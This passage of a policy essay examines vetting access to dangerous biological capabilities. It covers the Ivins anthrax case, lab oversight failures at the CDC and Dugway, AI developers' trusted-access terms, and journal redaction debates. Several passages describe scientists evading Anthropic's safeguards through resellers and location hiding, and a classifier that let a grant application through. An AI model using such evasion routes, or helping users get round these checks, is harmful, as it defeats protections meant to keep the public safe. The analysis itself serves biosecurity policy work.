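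The council also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the anthrax, according to a passage quoted on the blog emptywheel (2011). If the anthrax did come from the flask, someone must have grown at least one more batch from it. The material in the New York letters also differed physically from that in the Washington letters.

The extra step makes the process of elimination less reliable, because anyone who had obtained a small sample could have grown more. It does not clear Ivins, who had the skill and equipment to carry it out, and the Justice Department had itself described the flask as the "parent material". On the published evidence, Ivins is still the most likely culprit, but the Justice Department was more certain than the scientific evidence justified.

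This doubt matters less for background checks than one might expect. The strain came from its only recorded natural outbreak, in Texas in 1981, so the sender of the letters almost certainly got the anthrax from a laboratory, either directly or through someone who worked in one.

### Missed warnings

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, to study Ivins's medical records. The panel reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and therefore from having access to anthrax. The disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record", according to a passage quoted by ABC News (2011).

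CBS News' *Panel* describes how the screeners missed Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off the medical forms he filled in each year, but he gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the laboratory hired him, and he signed several waivers of his medical privacy. The investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters.

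Many of his colleagues also reported nothing, though they saw his physical and emotional condition getting worse in his last months at the laboratory. The Army withdrew his access to the anthrax strain only after the FBI had searched his house in November 2007. It suspended him from all laboratories the following March, when he failed to report an accident promptly.

The security risk assessment would probably not have stopped Ivins. Commitment to an institution disqualifies a person, but voluntary psychiatric treatment does not. Ivins was involuntarily committed only after the Army had suspended him, though the review panel credited the commitment with preventing a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*).

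The panel had the benefit of hindsight, since its members knew whom the FBI blamed. Its chair, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had advised the bureau on the investigation. The members found the FBI's case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). One warning sign they identified was that Ivins had put question marks beside some questions on a form in 1987. The blogger emptywheel agreed in *New Standard for Justice* (2011) that this should have raised concern, but found it odd that anyone was looking at it only then. Presumably, many harmless people also give strange answers on forms.

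None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The panel's most useful finding was that investigators had not asked any questions even though Ivins had given them a name and permission to ask.

### Personnel reliability programmes

Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes check their staff much more thoroughly. Their personnel reliability programmes may include psychological evaluations, polygraph tests, drug and alcohol tests, credit checks and continuing observation. After the FBI identified Ivins, officials considered similar measures for people who work with select agents. A federal working group suggested more frequent screening, random drug tests, closer monitoring of physical and mental health, and tighter scrutiny of foreign nationals, according to a news report posted by Rutgers NJMS (2010).

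The NSABB opposed a national programme of this kind in 2009. Weapons programmes guard items that exist in fixed quantities, but a person can grow a large amount of bacteria from a tiny sample, and most select agents also occur in nature. Weapons research had also been secret from the start, whereas most select agent research is unclassified and much of it takes place in universities. The board feared that intrusive checks would drive talented young scientists into other fields and push some research abroad. It also feared that the checks might increase the danger from insiders by isolating select agent researchers from other scientists.

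The NSABB concluded that a programme of extra tests to identify dangerous insiders might do more harm to public health and national security than the insiders themselves. The board relied on judgement rather than calculation, because it considered the insider risk uncertain, though probably small. Its other main objection, that there was little evidence the tests could identify dangerous people, was stronger.

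The National Academies illustrated the problem with a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Eight of the spies pass if examiners set it to fail only about 40 loyal employees. The test is the same in both cases and fairly accurate, but the difficulty is that spies are so rare.

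Credit checks are meant to find people who might take a bribe, but motives for spying seem to have changed. In an analysis of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007, cited by the National Academies, only one of those who began after 1990 did it purely for money, and divided loyalties had become a much more common motive. A credit check would also flag many young scientists with large student loans.

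Psychological tests may identify serious disorders, but studies of imprisoned terrorists have found no more mental illness among them than in the general population. Ivins is therefore a poor model for screening everyone else, even if the panel was right about him.

NSABB's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* (September 2011) recommended mostly ordinary good management. It advised employers to speak to a candidate's current supervisor instead of relying on letters of recommendation, and to run their own criminal checks. Staff should know how to report worrying behaviour, and the process should protect both the person who reports and the person they report. Scientists going through a difficult time should be able to stop working with select agents temporarily without being punished.

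The board again advised against the widespread use of mental health assessments, drug and alcohol tests, credit checks and polygraphs, particularly at universities. It left institutions to decide whether to use video monitoring and the two-person rule, under which nobody works alone. The rule would have been relevant to Ivins, because the FBI's suspicions concerned hours he had spent alone in the laboratory. But it can be expensive, especially for a small research group whose experiments run through the night.

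The Washington Times (2011) reported that the behavioural panel recommended making consent to release medical records a condition of a security clearance. This conflicts less with the NSABB's recommendation than it seems to, because the panel was considering people who already needed clearances, while the NSABB was also advising universities, where most researchers do not need one.

The National Academies and the NSABB both thought colleagues should report warning signs. The National Academies found good support for this in research on other insider attacks, which showed that people rarely act on impulse and often give some sign beforehand. However, much of this research looks back at people who went on to cause harm, so it doesn't show how many harmless colleagues display the same signs. If many do, the NSABB's protections for people who are reported would matter a great deal.

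The government eventually reserved the stricter checks for the most dangerous agents. A presidential order reproduced by CustomsMobile created Tier 1 for the select agents most suited to deliberate misuse. In addition to the FBI's check, laboratories must now assess the suitability of staff with access to these agents. This is a sensible compromise, but it is less selective than it sounds, since 119 of the 230 institutions registered in 2024 could hold Tier 1 agents.

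### A base-rate calculation

The polygraph example shows why a fairly accurate check can still refuse many more honest people than dangerous ones. The same arithmetic applies to any system that decides whom to admit. Suppose 100,000 people request access to something sensitive and ten of them are malicious. A check passes 90% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

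| | No check | The check works as described | Six attackers have genuine credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people admitted | 99,990 | 89,991 | 89,991 |
| Malicious people admitted | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Honest people refused | 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Malicious share of those admitted | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 90,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |

If the check works as described, the risk per admitted user falls ninefold. If instead six of the ten attackers are insiders with real credentials and the other four fail the check, as in the last column, the risk falls by only a third, and the check still turns away just as many honest people.

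Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attacker can do. Let $H$ be the average harm from each malicious person admitted, $C$ the cost of refusing an honest person, and $m$ the number of malicious people who pass. The check does more good than harm if

$$(10-m)H > 9{,}999\,C.$$

If refusing an honest researcher costs the equivalent of $1,000, the check is worthwhile when one attacker would do more than about $1.1 million of damage. With six insiders, that threshold rises to about $2.5 million. A pandemic would cost far more than either amount, so by this measure even a poor check could be worth having.

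Averages can be misleading, though, when a single success would be catastrophic. If each admitted attacker independently has a chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

| Chance that each attacker succeeds | Ten admitted | Six admitted | One admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50% |

A background check that stops four of ten attackers reduces the danger considerably when attacks are difficult, but almost not at all when they are easy, because any one of the remaining six would probably be enough to cause the harm. Background checks on their own are therefore least adequate for the most dangerous capabilities, which are also the ones people most want to protect with them.

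The comparison so far assumes that everyone would be admitted without the check. If an AI developer would otherwise refuse everyone, the same check adds one attacker, or six. Wybitul pointed out that asking for verification only instead of refusing leaves no honest user worse off. It can still leave the public less safe, so the benefits of admitting the 89,991 honest users have to justify the added risk.

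### Stolen and shared accounts

A laboratory can compare the person at the door with the photograph on a badge, but an AI developer that has checked a customer's identity usually sees only that someone has logged in to the account. If malicious people took over just one in 10,000 of the 89,991 accounts held by honest people, they would add nine attackers to the one who had passed the check. The total would be back to ten, and the developer would have refused 9,999 honest people without reducing the number of attackers.

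Vetted accounts are more attractive to steal because they give access to more. A developer can make theft harder by requiring a physical security key, but a key does not stop a researcher from lending the account to a student. Select agent approval belongs to a named person, and someone who works at two laboratories needs access approval at both. The closest equivalent for an AI service would be a separate login for each person, with no shared laboratory account.

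OpenAI already requires organisations that use GPT-Rosalind to restrict it to approved users, which leaves much of the enforcement to the customer. If a team shares one login, neither the customer nor the developer can easily tell who asked a suspicious question. The laboratory rule on escorts would be a reasonable model for occasional users, who could use an approved colleague's account only while that colleague was present.

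### Changes after approval

An honest applicant may become dangerous later. If that happens at a random point in a three-year approval, the person keeps access for an average of 18 months before the next renewal. Annual renewal would reduce the average to six months. Both averages apply only if the renewal detects the change, which a repeated search of old records probably would not. Ivins's problems began before he joined the laboratory, and the Army still granted him a clearance in 2004.

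Renewal is more useful for changes that are easy to verify, such as when people change jobs, finish projects or leave universities. A developer can withdraw access when the reason for it has ended, and can do so sooner if employers have to report departures. A private company can't expect to receive the FBI's arrest alerts, so it would depend more than the government does on reports from employers and on its own records of how people use the account.

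Those records give an AI developer one advantage over a laboratory. A scientist could remove a trace of bacteria without changing the number of vials in the freezer, but a developer can log every request and answer. It could notice that someone was using an account from an unfamiliar device or at odd hours.

Someone still has to act on the logs in time. Ivins's late nights in the lab became important evidence only years later, when investigators already had other reasons to suspect him. Logs that nobody reads can help identify an attacker afterwards and may deter a few people, but they will not prevent many attacks.

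Automated monitoring also has a base-rate problem. If software wrongly flagged 1% of the 89,991 honest accounts each month, it would flag about 900 honest people along with at most one attacker. Suspending all of them would be unreasonable. The developer might settle most cases by asking the user, or a supervisor who knew the project, a quick question, and could suspend only the few accounts that remained worrying or involved an immediate danger.

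In their advice on reporting systems, the National Academies found that people have to be able to raise a problem without being punished for it. Likewise, a researcher who suspects that someone else has used their login should be able to report it and get a new one within hours. If reporting it means losing access for months while the developer investigates, many researchers will change the password and say nothing.

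Vetting can also make an organisation careless. The National Academies cited a warning from industrial psychologists that theft may increase after an employer introduces an honesty test if managers trust the test and drop their other precautions. An AI developer is especially prone to this mistake because it vets users so that it can relax some safeguards. To guard against this, it can give approved users fuller answers but monitor them more closely than the public, as Anthropic does to some extent by keeping data from its vetted-access model for 30 days.

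## Institutions that vouch for their researchers

An employer knows things about a scientist that an FBI records search can't find, such as what they are meant to be working on and whether they have begun to behave oddly. Governments therefore leave much of the supervision of sensitive research to the institutions where it happens. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) explains this as a practical compromise. Federal agencies write the rules and punish violations, while institutions decide day to day who may handle what. AI developers have begun to rely on institutions in the same way, so it matters how well institutions have done this in biology.

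### Registration and inspection

A laboratory that wants to hold select agents must register with the government. It names a responsible official, who answers for its compliance, and runs its own access controls. Federal inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Many research institutions also have a biosafety committee, the kind of local panel that the Fink report recommended for screening experiments.

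The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it covered 230 institutions in 2024, of which 36% were academic and 13% federal. Inspectors made 196 visits. Laboratories sent in 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness or spread outside a laboratory. They also reported nine losses. Eight were record-keeping errors, and in the ninth case the laboratory found the missing material. Regulators did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and only two institutions were following corrective action plans.

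The regulators receive many reports and impose few penalties, which could mean that they are lenient. Institutions probably report as much as they do partly because they rarely lose their registration for admitting to an accident.

### The CDC's anthrax incident

The CDC helps run the select agent programme, which also regulates some of the CDC's own laboratories. In June 2014, staff in its bioterrorism laboratory were testing a faster way to detect anthrax. They thought they had killed the bacteria in their samples, so they moved the samples to less secure laboratories. Eight days later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a test plate from the same experiment.

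The CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, and nobody fell ill. Later experiments suggested that the bacteria in the samples sent out were probably dead. Frieden, the agency's director, told Congress that this was no excuse. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, he put most of the blame on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The scientists had also used a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have done, and they did not know the published research well enough to realise that their method was inadequate. Supervision, approval and training are the main things an institution is supposed to add when it vouches for its scientists.

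APHIS, which runs the Agriculture Department's half of the programme, then inspected the CDC. Its inspectors found that anthrax was kept in unlocked refrigerators and that disinfectant had expired, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Second investigation of CDC anthrax lapse finds more problems* (2014). They also had to track down missing containers of anthrax themselves, Lincoln Daily News reported in *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*.

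The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two others in 2006. In March 2014 the CDC's influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The recipients discovered this in May and told the CDC laboratory, but Frieden heard about it only in July. The CDC attributed the delay partly to staff not understanding the reporting rules for select agents, which the CDC itself enforces. Frieden conceded that the CDC had corrected individual mistakes over the years without dealing with the pattern.

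### Live anthrax from Dugway

On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment of supposedly dead anthrax from the US Army. The shipment came from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied killed anthrax to laboratories working on defences against it. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway produced 86 batches between 2004 and 2015 and issued a "death certificate" for each. When staff used a new method to retest the 33 batches Dugway still had, they found live spores in 17.

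Samples from those 17 batches had reached 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments. Nobody became ill, though 31 laboratory workers received antibiotics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016). The Army concluded that, because of existing safeguards, the shipments had posed no risk to public health.

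The official explanation changed over the year. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reported that a Pentagon review in July blamed Dugway's procedures and found that staff appeared to have followed them correctly. By December, Army investigators looking specifically at accountability had found that a "culture of complacency" had existed since at least 2008, that staff did not always follow the rules, and that some had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents behind the death certificates. Managers had played down earlier accidents or blamed outsiders.

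Even so, the investigators could not show that any one person or failure had caused the shipments. Scientists did not know enough about how reliably radiation kills anthrax spores or whether damaged spores can recover. The investigators recommended that the Army consider holding twelve people accountable: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians.

Dugway had mishandled shipments before. In 2007 it shipped anthrax with a certificate that the bacteria were dead, although its own test had found live ones. In 2010 it sent out more botulinum toxin than the packing slip stated. *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing transcript, records that the health department's inspector general sent a letter each time. That office had imposed 20 fines for select agent violations, totaling $2.4 million, but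 none on a federal laboratory, because the fine would only move public money between agencies. At the same hearing, a Pentagon official admitted that the Defense Department had not told its laboratories to check their own methods after the CDC's incident in 2014.

Inspections had not uncovered the problem either. They took place every two or three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for the announced ones and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there. The inspectors examined written procedures and the state of the building, but did not review how Dugway produced its killed anthrax. A CDC official told the committee that the programme sets broad standards and does not review each procedure at each laboratory. Passing an inspection therefore provided little evidence that the anthrax was dead.

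The regulators also had weaknesses. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the select agent programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. APHIS had inspected its own laboratories at least three times in 2015, according to The Express Tribune. An internal CDC review, *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, noted that registered laboratories had no standard way to identify their riskiest activities. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) shows that nobody knows how many similar failures to kill a pathogen occurred between 2003 and 2015.

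The formal arrangements still helped once a company had raised the alarm. Officials traced the samples through the original recipients, which had passed some of them on to about a hundred more laboratories. GAO's witness at the hearing gave the Pentagon roughly a B for this response and called the decade before it a failure. But the company had discovered the problem by testing what it received instead of relying on the certificate.

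### Biopreparat

The CDC and Dugway were careless but did not hide what their laboratories were for, whereas the Soviet programme Biopreparat did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat as a case in which researchers did not know the aim of their own work. The programme existed to develop and produce biological weapons, but most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science because their superiors had not told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

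Most of the checks described so far would have failed here. A scientist who signed a statement of peaceful purpose would have been sincere, a background check would have found nothing, and the employer would have vouched for its staff. A researcher who reported concerns internally would have reached managers who already knew.

An AI developer with such an institution as a customer would see many plausible projects, each described honestly by the person doing it. Dividing a weapons programme among staff is like splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts, except that the people asking don't know what the parts are for. The developer would be most likely to notice the programme if it compared requests across the whole institution. Anthropic's new storage system might make this harder because it leaves human review to the customer by default, so the first people to read a suspicious exchange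 could be the ones concealing the programme.

### The duties in OpenAI's biology terms

OpenAI asks organisations to accept duties much like those of a registered laboratory if they want to use its mainline models for biology. Someone with authority to sign confirms that the application is accurate "after due inquiry", and the organisation warrants that it has certain controls. The record in biology gives some idea of how each duty might fail.

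| Duty | What the customer promises | A comparable failure in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The application is true, and the customer will report changes | Dugway certified live anthrax as dead |
| Reporting channels | Misconduct policies and ways to raise concerns, such as anonymous reporting | Many of Bruce Ivins's colleagues saw his condition worsen and reported nothing |
| Insider-risk controls | Measures such as regular access reviews, divided duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate | Dugway did not keep its video surveillance working |
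| A named lead | One person oversees access to the model and responds to insider threats | Dugway did not make sure its biosafety officer was qualified |
| Notice | The customer tells OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected or actual misuse or unauthorised access | Frieden learned of the H5N1 mix-up about two months after his agency's laboratory did |

A false statement on the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the customer must also cover OpenAI's costs. This gives a university's lawyers a reason to care who has a login. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to cover these costs are exempt, so OpenAI has some of the same difficulty with public laboratories that the inspector general had with Dugway.

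The 24-hour deadline starts when a customer suspects an incident, so the customer can't wait for an internal inquiry to finish. However, the terms don't promise that an organisation will keep its access if it reports promptly, so a laboratory manager has the same reason to stay silent as a researcher whose login someone else has used. Select agent laboratories submitted 273 release reports in a year when none lost its registration. OpenAI might hear about more incidents if it said in advance that promptly reporting a minor one would not normally lead to suspension.

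The terms allow OpenAI to demand documents but do not mention inspections. A document can show that an organisation has an insider-risk policy, much as Dugway's paperwork showed that it had a procedure for killing anthrax. To find out whether the policy works, OpenAI would have to look at how people use the model.

Reading a small sample would not be enough. Suppose that ten of an institution's 10,000 conversations in a month are worrying, and that reviewers read a random 5%. The chance that they miss all ten is about

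$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The Army's investigators had the same difficulty with anthrax. To be certain that a batch contained no live spores, they would have had to test all of it, which would have used it up. Conversations are easier to check because software can screen every one without destroying it and send only the most unusual ones to a person.

### "Know Your Scientist"

Feldman and colleagues want developers to combine an institution's assurance about a researcher with checks of their own. Their three-tier proposal covers AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new design would be dangerous, so developers should also consider whether they trust the person making it. They borrow the approach from banks, which must identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions.

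In Tier I, a researcher applies through their institution, which confirms who they are, judges whether the proposed use is legitimate, and vouches for them. The developer decides which institutions to trust and sets a higher standard for riskier tools. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a good compliance record. Anyone on a government sanctions or terrorism list, or with a conviction under biological weapons laws, is excluded. An institution may sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar, if it accepts responsibility for them.

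In Tier II, software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match leads to a review that considers the declared project. Someone developing an influenza vaccine could continue after producing a design that resembled a viral protein, but the same result would lead to a more serious inquiry if the declared project were about mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to cells.

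Tier III tracks behaviour over time, such as repeated flagged designs or use that doesn't fit the stated research. A person would have to review the case before the developer suspended anyone.

Dugway would probably have passed most of Tier I, because it was a government laboratory with a federal registration and an important defensive mission. Its violations in 2007 and 2010 might have counted against it, but only if the developer had known about them, and even the Pentagon's leaders apparently were not tracking them at the time. Tiers II and III are therefore more valuable than Tier I, because they let the developer check the institution's judgement against what its researchers actually do.

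The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who caused trouble could lose access for everyone there, and developers would share a list of excluded users and institutions so that offenders could not move to another company. This would give universities a strong reason to vet people carefully, but also to keep quiet about incidents. A mistaken entry on the list could shut a scientist out of many tools at once, so the appeals process seems too important to leave to each developer, as Feldman and colleagues do.

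They concede that a well-resourced government could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider could stay within the limits of a real project while learning something harmful. They think the scheme would work best against people acting alone. That seems right, because someone acting alone would have to persuade an existing institution to take responsibility for them rather than set one up.

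### Anthropic's five biology cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The scientists worked in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they reached the models through resellers or by hiding their location.

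| Subject | Who asked | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Apparently civilian researchers, seeking a grant for work at a military institute | Blocked the requests about the grant; Claude later helped to edit write-ups of the research |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Blocked high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones for planning, analysis and writing |
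| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A reseller's customer, seeking a grant for a state-associated disease laboratory | Blocked nothing; Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme, looking for painkillers and other drugs | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national research programme, with mostly medical aims | Let the work proceed largely unimpeded |

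None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. However, the operator of the reselling platform in the chikungunya case returned within days and also began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models.

Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their identities because exposure could put people or laboratories at risk and because it was unsure of the scientists' aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company judged that the bird flu researcher had received limited, mostly clerical help. It was more concerned that research groups with the skills and materials to make dangerous viruses were going to some trouble to use American models.

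The venom and toxin work went ahead because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, while these researchers were designing new molecules that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, because it can't reliably identify what an expert intends. It argued that developers need "account and institutional signals" to judge whether a user is legitimate, and stored records to detect misuse. It also argued that they should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes.

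### Koblentz's objection

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disputed how much anyone should infer from these cases. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens were endemic in parts of the world and a current threat to public health, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military affiliation does not make an institute part of a weapons programme either. The US military also studies infectious diseases, because they can endanger its troops.

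Koblentz is right about affiliation, but his point about endemic pathogens is weaker, because Anthropic worried less about the choice of virus than about plans to make chikungunya more transmissible and bird flu better adapted to mammals. Anthropic also argued that an endemic virus could suit an attacker, since people might mistake a deliberate release for a natural outbreak, and the venom case did not involve a pathogen.

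The scientists' efforts to evade Anthropic's controls are ambiguous too. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may also want the best tools for their careers. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues. Because Anthropic blocks whole countries, an honest virologist in one of them has to break the rules to use Claude. Evasion would be a better warning sign if honest researchers in those countries could apply openly for access.

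### Does affiliation separate the cases?

On the published evidence, affiliation is a poor way to tell these cases apart. All five researchers seem to have had institutional or state backing. Anthropic investigated the chikungunya request further because of the military institute, but the classifier had already blocked the request for its content. In the other cases, too, whether a request got through depended on its subject and the model. The orthopoxvirus application, from a state-associated laboratory, went through because it focused on weakening a virus.

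Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many had notable potential for misuse. If, for example, seven did, blocking everyone with such an affiliation would also have stopped about 28 ordinary projects, and the seven might not have included any weapons research.

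A similar affiliation can also count for or against a user depending on the country. Under "Know Your Scientist", a government laboratory with a biosafety committee and public funding looks trustworthy. Several of the researchers in Anthropic's cases might have met much the same standard if they had worked in the United States. A developer that accepts an American military laboratory and rejects a foreign one is mostly judging the two governments. That may be reasonable, but confirming a user's employer doesn't help the developer make that judgment.

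Affiliation is more useful for ruling out novices. A person with no training, laboratory or colleagues would struggle to get a university to vouch for them, and Anthropic's classifier was aimed at such people. An affiliation can also give investigators someone to contact when a request looks odd. But it is little help in judging whether a professional scientist's work is defensive or offensive, which was the difficult question in all five cases.

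To answer that question, Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A developer could check the publications and ask about the funding, but it is poorly placed to judge whether a country has a secret weapons programme. Intelligence agencies normally make that judgement.

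But a developer may see things a government cannot. The toxin researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague. Someone who read only the reports would have learned little, while Anthropic could see both the research and the instruction to obscure it. The instruction is more informative than the researcher's affiliation, though it could have an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished work.

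Anthropic voluntarily passed its findings in the chikungunya case to government authorities and other AI companies. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the company for catching and publishing the cases, but said that no American policy requires developers to assess their models for serious biological risks. Gounder notes that no American law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish what it found.

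## Redacted papers and selective sharing

When Anthropic described its five biology cases, it told readers roughly what the scientists had asked for but withheld their names. Scientific journal editors have faced similar decisions for more than twenty years. They can publish a worrying paper in full, reject it, or print most of it and share the sensitive part with selected readers. An AI model that receives a grey-zone request can similarly answer, refuse, or explain the subject in general terms without the details. Journals have found partial publication with selective sharing very hard to carry out.

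### The editors' statement of 2003

In January 2003 editors, scientists and officials met in Washington to discuss what journals should do about papers that might help terrorists. The 32 people listed on the resulting statement included Gerald Fink, whose committee was still writing its report, and the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Journal of Virology*, which had published the mousepox paper. The Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) agreed in *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* that an editor might occasionally decide that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, in which case the paper "should be modified, or not be published".

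The group gave editors no test for recognising such a paper. It believed some information was too dangerous to print but admitted that it could not capture it "with lists or definitions". It also said that papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work, partly because biodefence depends on verified results. An editor who removes the sensitive details from a paper may break this rule.

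Few journals seem to have prepared for the problem. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

### The milk paper of 2005

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin and estimated that it could kill hundreds of thousands of people. They wanted dairies to pasteurise milk more effectively and test it for the toxin, which Wein thought would add about a cent to the price of a half-gallon.

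The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005. Wein had already sent it to an emergency-preparedness official at the US health department (HHS) and took the lack of a reply to mean there was no problem, according to CBS News. Then another HHS official, Stewart Simonson, wrote to the academy that the research was a "roadmap for terrorists", the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. The academy held the paper back for about a month while it talked to the government, then published it on 28 June. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the published version had no substantive changes.

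The delay did produce a correction. During the talks, the academy's president, Bruce Alberts, learned that dairies had improved their pasteurisation since 2001, so the estimated death toll was probably too high. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that Wein agreed. HHS could have pointed this out without delaying the paper if it had replied when Wein first sent it.

Alberts still wanted the paper published because it would alert the public and state governments, who could help get the remaining dairies to adopt the better process. A redacted version would have served this purpose badly, because the weak points an attacker would look for were the same ones dairies needed to fix, and there were too many dairies, inspectors and state officials to brief in private.

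### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, the NSABB received two H5N1 papers from teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted the other to *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at an influenza conference and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The main finding was therefore public before the board could advise withholding it, and only the details could still be withheld.

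In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals remove the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need could still receive them. The board could not compel the journals or the authors to comply, but they agreed. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government provide a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing information to every responsible scientist who asked.

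The government never produced a working plan. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for sending out the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* points out that it was unclear who had the right to choose the recipients, since one of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

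American law made selective sharing difficult. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research had to be either open to everyone or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that redaction was therefore not an option unless the government invoked export controls. Classifying the H5N1 papers would also have been impractical, because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

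Even a willing agency would have had a difficult job. The laboratories that most needed to recognise a dangerous change in the virus were in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people, and many of their staff had no connection to the US government. A longer list of recipients would have been more useful but less secure. Suppose that each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the details in a given year. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak that year is

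$$1-0.999^{50} \approx 5\%,$$

and with 1,000 recipients it is about 63%. The figures are invented, but they show why selective sharing is better suited to information that few people need.

### The reversal of March 2012

In February 2012, during the influenza researchers' voluntary pause, the World Health Organization brought together scientists and public-health officials in Geneva. Twenty-two of them, from 11 countries, called for the journals to publish both papers in full, though not immediately.

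The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of the papers. At the end of March the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board said it did so because the research now seemed less dangerous, in particular because Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets which caught his virus through the air had not died from it. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH afterwards that the meeting had been one-sided.

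*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Michael Imperiale, who was also on the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and NIH had not followed the board's original advice. His account leaves out that the journals had agreed at first and that the board later changed its advice. How much the new evidence mattered is hard to tell, because the board was choosing between full publication and a form of redaction that nobody had found a way to carry out.

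The case did change how some journals work. The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine papers with possible dual-use concerns. By 2025 it had rejected none of them on safety or security grounds, though it had asked authors for changes. Journals that publish this kind of research have usually asked authors to add more about their safety precautions, which tends to make papers longer, and often print an editorial about the benefits. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, still recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies develop criteria for redaction.

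### The Dutch export licence

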